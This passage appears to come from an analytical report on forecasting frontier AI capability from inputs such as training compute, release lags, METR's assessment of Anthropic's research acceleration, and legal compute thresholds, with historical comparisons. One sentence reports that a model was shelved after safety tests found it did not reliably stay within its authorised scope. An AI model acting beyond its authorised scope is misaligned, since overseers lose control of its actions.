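Iraq had lost equipment and money by 2002, but it still had many of the old programme's scientists. A capacity index would have fallen somewhat between 1990 and 2002, whereas the programme went from very large to nothing. Better weights couldn't have fixed this mismatch, because the government's decision wasn't among the inputs.

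Evidence about particular purchases was misleading too. Much of the 2002 case depended on high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enrichment centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were probably for conventional rockets. Counts of AI chips can mislead in the same way, since the same chips can train a frontier model or serve customers.

### The Global Health Security Index

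The Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, and ranked the United States first among 195 countries. It scores countries from 0 to 100 for six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment, which covers things like political stability and infrastructure. The overall score is a weighted average:

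$$\text{GHS}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k s_{ck}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

It had some early support, though COVID-19 was a much harder test. A briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, cites an earlier validation in which a measure of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each additional 10 points.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider et al., 2020) compared the index with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020) also found the index unhelpful among the rich countries of the OECD. By 2022, most published tests had concluded that the index failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI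 puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

Part of the problem was that these tests came early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between the index and deaths per person in Britain and the larger European Union countries. It was 0.52 at first, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The countries and their scores were the same throughout, so a researcher could have reached opposite conclusions by choosing a different month.

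Reported deaths are also a poor measure of actual deaths. Countries with few tests and weak death records report few COVID-19 deaths, however many people die, and they tend to score badly on the index. Rich countries also have older populations, which are more vulnerable to the disease. Both problems make well-prepared countries look worse than they are.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would have been normal without the pandemic. They then compared each country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if its people had died at American COVID-19 rates for their age:

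$$\text{CMR}_c = \frac{\text{excess deaths}_c}{\sum_i u_i\,p_{ci}}$$

CMR stands for comparative mortality ratio, $u_i$ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group *i*, and $p_{ci}$ is the number of people in that group in country *c*. Suppose two countries each have 30,000 excess deaths. If American rates would give the younger country 20,000 deaths and the older one 40,000, their ratios are 1.5 and 0.75.

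Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per person was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it. After an adjustment for income, each additional 5 points on the index was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave almost identical results. The United States still had only the 41st lowest ratio of 57 high-income countries.

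However, this result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they used estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist* instead, the association disappeared. In countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three organisations estimate deaths with statistical models.

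Ledesma and colleagues plausibly suggest that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths. But IHME's model has to predict deaths from other facts about each country. If those facts resemble the indicators in the index, some of the correlation comes from the model. It also matters that several of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

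A later study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), added the corrections one at a time. Before any correction, reported death rates 300 days after a country's first case were 3% higher for each 10% increase in the index. They were 7% lower after correcting for missing data, and 10% lower after also correcting for age. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures include zero, and the range for the third just reaches zero.

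*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoided most of the modelling. It calculated excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older populations have more expected deaths. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the association was weaker and usually not statistically significant.

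This suggests that the index mostly separates rich countries from poorer ones. Advanced economies scored 58 on average, and emerging economies scored 47. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study doesn't rule out some benefit from preparedness among similar countries.

In Ledesma and colleagues' main analysis, the index's risk environment score had a correlation of −0.59 with the mortality ratio, compared with −0.39 for the whole index. Government effectiveness, one part of the risk environment score, had a correlation of −0.60 on its own. The more specific preparations had much weaker correlations, at −0.14 for laboratories, −0.11 for the epidemiology workforce and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The risk environment was also the only category that stayed associated with lower mortality when Ledesma and colleagues used the other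 two sets of death estimates.

A single rating of government would therefore have predicted deaths better than the whole index. Ledesma and colleagues defend the index as an inventory of resources and plans, and say its makers never meant it to predict outcomes. That is fair, but many readers will take a preparedness ranking as a forecast of who will do well.

### Computing power and performance

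The closest parallel to training compute comes from older kinds of computing. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected performance and computing records in five fields and fitted a straight line to each:

$$\text{performance} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{computing power})$$

The slope, *b*, is the gain from ten times as much computing power. The last column of the table shows the same test run on the changes from one observation to the next.

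| Field | Observations | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 22 | Error 0.33°F lower | 94% | 37% |
| Temperature, 7 days ahead | 18 | Error 0.30°F lower | 73% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
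| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Success rate 43 points higher | 85% | 18% |

Elo points measure the strength of players. A lead of 242 points means an expected score of about 80% against the weaker player.

Chess shows why the gains follow the logarithm of computing power. If each player has 10 possible moves at every turn, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead, so each extra move takes ten times the computation. Weather forecasting is similar, because doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

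Any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate, even if neither affects the other. The last column of the table checks for this by comparing changes in computing power with changes in performance. If more computing power improves performance quickly, large increases in computing should come with large improvements. The correlation between changes is much weaker than the correlation between levels everywhere except in protein folding, where there are only four changes to compare. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, it is too weak to distinguish from chance.

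Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is harsh, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine and because comparing changes magnifies errors in the data. To show that computing power causes the gains, they rely on experiments in each field. American government forecasters, for example, can let a forecast run for twice its normal time and see whether it improves. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, estimated a gain of 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed.

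These experiments show that computing power helps, but not that it produced 88% of the progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. As with language models, if we regress performance on computing power alone, we attribute to hardware much of the improvement that came from software. Thompson and colleagues partly recognise this in their conclusion, which includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

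In protein folding, better methods may account for most of the improvement that accompanied greater computing power. Across the five programs in the main analysis, ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on the 100-point scale, but the five include both versions of AlphaFold, which also used new methods. In a separate test, the team behind Rosetta@home, a project that borrows volunteers' computers, gave its own method more computing power. Ten times as much added only 0.3 to 0.8 points, according to the paper's regression table. (The text gives gains of 3% to 8%, which don't match the table.)

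The Rosetta@home test kept the method the same and changed only computing power, which therefore explained 77% to 97% of the variation. An input can explain a high percentage of the variation even when the gain from it is very small.

The oil result is the hardest to believe. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that growth alone would have raised its drilling success rate by about 228 points. Thompson and colleagues estimate that drilling also became harder by 14 points a year, which would have lowered the rate by about 294 points over 21 years. A success rate can't move by more than 100 points, so neither figure makes sense on its own. The regression probably assigned large, nearly offsetting effects to two steady trends. The researchers had also planned to study four oil companies but had good enough data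 for only one.

Weather forecasting is the most convincing case. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while computing power grew roughly 100-million-fold. A line fitted to forecast error and computing power predicts a fall of about 2.7°F for that growth, close to the actual 2.8°F. This isn't an independent test, because the line was fitted to the same data, but the relationship stayed similar over 45 years.

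### When input measures predict well

Input measures seem to predict best when the relationship between inputs and outcomes is stable, the outcome is clear, and the weights have been fitted to past results. Four fields are too few to prove a general rule, but the failures are easier to explain by these conditions than by the number or quality of the indicators. The GHS Index, for example, had far more indicators than CINC, and they were carefully chosen.

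A weather service with a faster computer runs a more detailed version of much the same calculation, so the relationship between computing power and forecast quality is fairly stable. Steel became less important to military power as weapons changed, but the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) kept steel's weight the same. Input measures are worse at predicting nuclear programmes, because a government can start or stop one without much immediate change in its scientists or industry. An analyst then needs evidence about the decision itself, which a more detailed count of the inputs won't provide.

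A clear outcome matters because a measure can look like a good or bad predictor depending on which outcome researchers compare it with. They can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer reading. But researchers still disagree about many countries' pandemic death tolls, and they can reasonably disagree about who won a war.

Fitting the weights helped most for military disputes, where there were many past results. Fitting them would be much harder for nuclear weapons, which only ten states have built. Weights fitted to COVID-19 deaths would come from a single pandemic and could be wrong for a disease that mainly killed children.

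Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Benchmark scores are a clearer outcome than victory in war but a less clear one than temperature. The conversion from compute to capability is stable within a model family, but reasoning models changed it across the industry. There are few frontier developers to fit weights to, which makes AI more like the nuclear case than the military one in this respect.

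## Performance that is seen only after release

Released models may not show the full capability their developers have, because of delay, selection or altered form. Delay means that a model exists for some time, possibly months, before the public can test it. Selection means that a developer never releases some models, or gives them only to chosen customers. Altered form means that the released version differs from the one the company uses itself.

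### Delay

Let *C* be the capability of the best model inside the leading company, measured on the ECI (Epoch's combined benchmark score), and suppose it rises by *r* points a year. If the company releases each model *L* years after finishing it, the public frontier *P* is

$$P(t) = C(t-L), \qquad C-P = rL, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = r\left(1-\frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

If *r* is 15 points a year, a six-month lag puts the public frontier 7.5 points below the actual frontier. As long as the lag stays at six months, the public frontier also rises by 15 points a year, so outsiders underestimate the level but can still measure the trend correctly.

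A changing lag distorts the trend too. If the internal frontier rises a steady 15 points a year and the lag grows from two months to six within a year, that year's releases reflect only eight months of progress. The public frontier then rises 10 points, and outsiders see an apparent slowdown. If the lag shrinks from six months to two, the releases reflect 16 months of progress, so the public frontier rises 20 points and outsiders see an apparent acceleration.

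The gap between a company's internal capability and that of its public model also changes between releases. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, three months after finishing it, and its internal capability improves by 1.25 points a month. The company is 3.75 points ahead of its public model on release day and about 11.25 points ahead just before the next release.

Unequal release lags can reverse a ranking. If a leader has 154 points but releases with a six-month lag, the public sees only 146.5 points. A rival that has 150 points and releases at once then appears to be 3.5 points ahead, although it is 4 points behind.

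These are some lags that outsiders can date, at least roughly:

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | Announced in December 2024 | April 2025 | Nearly 4 months or more |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Finished training in July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | Over 3 months so far |
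| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Finished training in August or September 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | Over 1 month so far |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Finished training in September or October 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months so far |

The GPT-4 date comes from OpenAI's system card for the model. The Anthropic dates come from METR's investigation of the company, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For other models, there is only a sign of some lag. For instance, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025, but the test date doesn't establish when training ended.

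The frontier has risen faster since the speed-up of 2024, so a shorter lag before release can now hide as much progress as GPT-4's did. If the earlier rate was about 8 points a year, GPT-4's seven-month lag hid just under 5 points. At 15 points a year, a lag of just under four months hides the same amount.

Even this probably overstates what the public was missing in August 2022. OpenAI spent much of the lag testing and improving GPT-4, so the model it had at the start wasn't yet the one it released.

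### Selection and altered form

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*), so a chart of OpenAI's public models would skip 6.1.

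OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, and its score may have been excellent. If stronger models are more likely to fail tests of their behavior, the public record will tend to lack the strongest ones. Developers have also always had reason to hold back models that perform worse than they hoped.

Restricting access to a model can hinder outside measurement almost as much as not releasing it. Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Mythos stood out more than any other model on the company's own index, scoring roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. But Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch, which runs the main public index, had published no official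 score for Mythos. Outside estimates put it on the existing trend.

Release in altered form is harder to document, because it requires scores for both versions of a model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of Anthropic's internal models have the same dates on METR's chart as public ones, and interpreted each pair as different versions of one pretrained model. The internal versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is only about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace. If dprkay has read the chart correctly, the altered versions released to the public scored only slightly lower in these two cases.

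The gap between what a company and the public get from a model could be larger when the company also runs its own copy with more computation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain from longer reasoning suggests. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI companies get much more from the same models than the public does because they can afford far more compute.

All of this biases a regression of released performance on inputs. Suppose there are six models, two at each of three levels of training compute, with each level ten times the one below. The average score rises by 9 points per level, from 141 to 150 to 159. At each level, one model scores 4 points above the average and the other 4 below. The table shows the slope an outsider would estimate.

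| What outsiders see | Estimated gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| All six models | 9.0 points |
| The strongest model is missing because its developer thinks it unsafe | 7.3 points |
| The weaker of the two largest models is missing because it disappointed | 10.7 points |
| All six, but the two largest appear in a form that scores 4 points lower | 7.0 points |

The direction of the bias depends on why models are missing, which the released scores alone can't show. A slope that falls over time could mean that compute has become less useful or that developers have become more cautious about releasing models.

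If every released model lost the same 4 points, the slope would stay at 9 and only the predicted level would be too low. The slope changes when restrictions affect the largest models more than the others, and developers worry most about those models.

An analyst who pairs a model with the chips its developer held at release will also overstate the inputs, because the developer trained the model earlier, when it had fewer chips. If the chip stock triples each year and the delay between training and release is six months, the analyst overstates the stock by a factor of 1.7, equivalent to about 2 ECI points.

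### METR's investigation of Anthropic

One way around all three problems is to let outsiders into the company, as Anthropic did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

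Anthropic gave METR broad access. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in many areas, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

The public estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On dprkay's reading of the chart, scores now rise about 29 points a year, which implies that they rose about 15 points a year before. AECI points don't convert exactly into ECI points, because the two indices use different benchmarks.

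METR is less confident than that interval suggests. Overall, it judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because, METR says, it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz thinks these internal models also rule out the argument, which one could make from public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

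Epoch AI's scores for public models allow a rough check. Anthropic's scores rose 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.6) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 (146.4). They then rose about 18 points a year to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 (156.2), 1.4 times the earlier rate. If the second period is extended to Claude Fable 5 in June (162.5), its rate is about 23 points a year, nearly 1.9 times the earlier rate. The agreement with METR may be luck, because each score has a margin of error of several points and the later scores come from a newer edition of the index. An estimate from releases alone also depends heavily on which model is last in the series.

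Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's report, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". That evidence includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as limits on data or compute for experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

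Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and notes that OpenAI has published more detail about its own research. METR acknowledges that readers have to take its judgement largely on trust.

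### Is the acceleration real, and is it new?

The 1.9 figure depends on where one puts the break. When Anthropic fitted its own trend in spring 2026, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. So few models came after the break that Mythos Preview dominated the result. METR's interval is narrower than those two figures would suggest, probably because METR had more models.

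A jump and a steeper trend can also look alike. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's data quite well, as does a slope 1.69 times the earlier one if it starts ten weeks later. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, these slopes give about 24 or 25 points over the next year instead of 29. dprkay doesn't dispute that the current rate may be about double the earlier one, but suspects that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

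The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts the faster rate but questions its cause. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not double until late 2025. Each company has had one such speed-up, and Anthropic's could be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then.

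METR's report gives some support for this. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it lists Anthropic's unusually low early growth rate as a reason it might be overstating the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for that gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

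METR nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the 80% figure is taken literally, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. The guess answers nostalgebraist only if the reasons for it are good, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favours a cause other than AI, but that cause is also redacted.

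Cotra offers a consistency check. For overall progress to double while training compute grows as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If people and experiments contribute equally to research, AI must then multiply researchers' labour by the square of that, 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, so their agreement with Cotra's figure adds little support for it.

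A late switch to reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic on a new, steady slope, while AI that speeds up its own development could make the slope steeper still. Three internal models from a few months of 2026 are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their finding leaves open how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both claims could be true if Anthropic increased its spending on staff, data or experiments more quickly while its training runs grew at their usual rate.

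The AECI covers tasks that a program or another model can mark. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the faster pace may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR also gives reasons why the estimated pace could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently and that the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

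### Inferring an unreleased model

Suppose a company's best public model scores 160 and came out four months ago. If the lag before release was two to seven months, the company has had 6 to 11 months to improve on it. That would add 7 to 13 points at the public frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, or 13 to 24 points at 1.9 times that pace. The company's best internal model could therefore score from 167 to 184, provided that the company has kept improving its models and its internal progress is close to one of these trends.

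Knowing Anthropic's training compute would not have narrowed this range much. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, fivefold annual growth adds about 6 points a year, and better methods add roughly 7. An outsider who knew the size of every Anthropic training run would have predicted about 13 points a year and, if METR is right, missed an acceleration that had another cause. Figures on research spending might have helped, but Anthropic doesn't publish them in enough detail.

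A leading developer probably has a better model than its public one, since METR found three such models at Anthropic. A few months without a release are weak evidence that progress has stalled, because a company may have finished a model and decided not to release it. A lead of 3 or 4 points between two developers' public models is little evidence of which has the better model in-house.

Inputs are more useful for ruling things out. A company with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to have a secret model ahead of theirs, because copying and better methods have not so far closed even a tenfold compute gap. But inputs can't rule out a hidden lead at a company that has plenty of compute.

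Companies' own reports don't reliably supply the missing information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

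Even private evidence may not be enough to judge a model before release. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Although METR had seen non-public material, it found the staff survey behind the argument too small and too loosely worded, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence, but accepted it because of what emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

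## What can be estimated before release

Before outsiders can test a model, they can most easily estimate the size of its training run, but this is only loosely related to performance. The model's error on unseen text is more closely related, but outsiders learn it only if the developer publishes it. Outsiders can also use statistical methods to forecast test scores directly, though these forecasts are usually for the frontier as a whole and not for a particular company's next model.

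### The size of a training run

The formula 6*ND* requires a model's size and token count, which developers rarely reveal in advance. Analysts can instead work from the hardware:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

*C* is training compute in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips, *p* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. The utilisation, *u*, is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve. It is usually well below half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

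GPT-4 is a good test case because some of its details leaked. Transformer reports an analysis of the leaked data by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. With 35% utilisation and 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the run comes to

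$$25{,}000 \times 3.12\times10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 8.2\times10^{6} \approx 2.2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A 90-day run at 30% utilisation gives $1.8\times10^{25}$, and a 100-day run at 40% gives $2.7\times10^{25}$. The range is narrow only because the leak included the chip count and the duration.

For an unreleased model, an analyst has to guess both. Suppose the best guess is 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$, running for 90 days at 35% utilisation. That gives $2.7\times10^{26}$ FLOP. If the chip count and the duration could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and utilisation by a factor of 1.4, independent errors combine to a factor of

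$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 1.4)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2} \approx 1.9$$

The run is then probably between $1.4\times10^{26}$ and $5.3\times10^{26}$ FLOP. At 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, that uncertainty changes the predicted score by only 2.6 points either way. An analyst who assumes the wrong number format could also be off by up to another factor of two, because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

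The same formula can show which runs are too large to be plausible. Transformer quotes an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and another estimate that 44% of its compute went to serving users. If all the GPUs were H100s and the remaining 56% were used for a single 90-day run, they could supply about $7.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP. This is further evidence against the estimate of $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which would have taken all 500,000 GPUs almost nine months.

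Costa's audit, which runs to August 2026, found no estimate of training compute for any closed model released that year. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November, gives a fivefold annual growth rate for frontier training compute but no figures for individual runs. Applying that rate to Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 ($5\times10^{26}$ in July 2025) gives about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP for the largest runs of November 2026.

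The largest known data centre could carry out a run of that size. Epoch estimates the capacity of Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would also supply about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. This does not show that anyone has done such a run.

Outsiders also get some advance warning from data centres, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, enough for about $10^{28}$ FLOP in 90 days. But this capacity is only an upper limit on training compute, and developers can use far less, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

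### Legal compute thresholds

Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that level, or of learning that it will, which can be long before anyone has tested the finished model. California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses $10^{26}$.

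Epoch AI's estimates show how three similarly capable models compare with these thresholds:

| Model | ECI | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above $10^{25}$? | Above $10^{26}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | $5\times10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | $6.6\times10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Just over 148 | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | No | No |

If the estimates are right, only Grok 4, the weakest of the three models, is above the American threshold. GPT-5, which led the index when it came out, is below it, but would be above it if its compute were underestimated by a factor of 1.5. Kimi K2.5 is below both thresholds, though it scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the compute.

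Epoch AI raises three objections to compute thresholds in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Google has an interest here because laws that use these thresholds apply to its models. All three objections concern changes since the EU drafted its law, when pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model.

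One objection is that equal amounts of compute can have very different effects. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 50% on MATH Level 5. Its reasoning model o1, at the high setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch thinks o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. At the earlier rate of about 12 percentage points on GPQA for each tenfold increase in compute, 10% more pretraining compute would have added only about half a point. Part of o1's gain came from longer reasoning before each answer, which uses no training compute.

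Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. It used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. In a scaling law based on total training compute, this counts as an increase in compute of about 20%.

Epoch also objects that the totals leave out some of the compute behind a model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic training data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order, since revoked, did not. Neither covers compute for reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

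It isn't obvious how to count this compute fairly. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP and then distills it into a student using another $5\times10^{24}$. The student's own compute is below the EU threshold, but adding the teacher's puts it well above. If the developer makes ten students, including the teacher's compute in each total would count the same operations ten times. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among them would give each student a total of $8\times10^{24}$, which is below the threshold.

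The remaining objection is that the model is only one part of the product users get. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model tools for working on software. OpenAI's o3 does substantially better with tools than without, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

Pretraining methods also improve, so models just below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. At the earlier estimate of 7 ECI points a year, they gain 14 points in two years. Epoch considers this problem less serious because lawmakers could update the threshold from time to time. Updating it wouldn't help much with reasoning training, distillation and tools, because nobody knows how to convert them into an equivalent amount of pretraining.

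Epoch nevertheless defends using compute thresholds only to select models for closer testing, which doesn't require a threshold to predict how well the models will do. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before a training run begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. The developers that spend the most on compute will also probably continue to produce the most capable models.

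When a threshold decides which models to test, missing a capable model matters more than testing a weak one. The EU threshold misses Kimi K2.5, which is a capable model. Lowering it to $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP would catch Kimi K2.5 but still miss DeepSeek-V3.2, at $4.2\times10^{24}$. Epoch suggests combining compute with test results, or regulating whole organisations. A rule based on a company's total research compute would cover GPT-5 regardless of the size of its final training run, but it might miss a small company that distils a larger one's models.

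### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting text that its developer has kept out of the training data:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\ell}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15. On average, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

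Jakub Pachocki proposed a common scale in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives results for the company's models on a sample of its internal code. Microsoft has since added a result of its own. The middle column converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model, or what OpenAI associates with this level |
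|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.819 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
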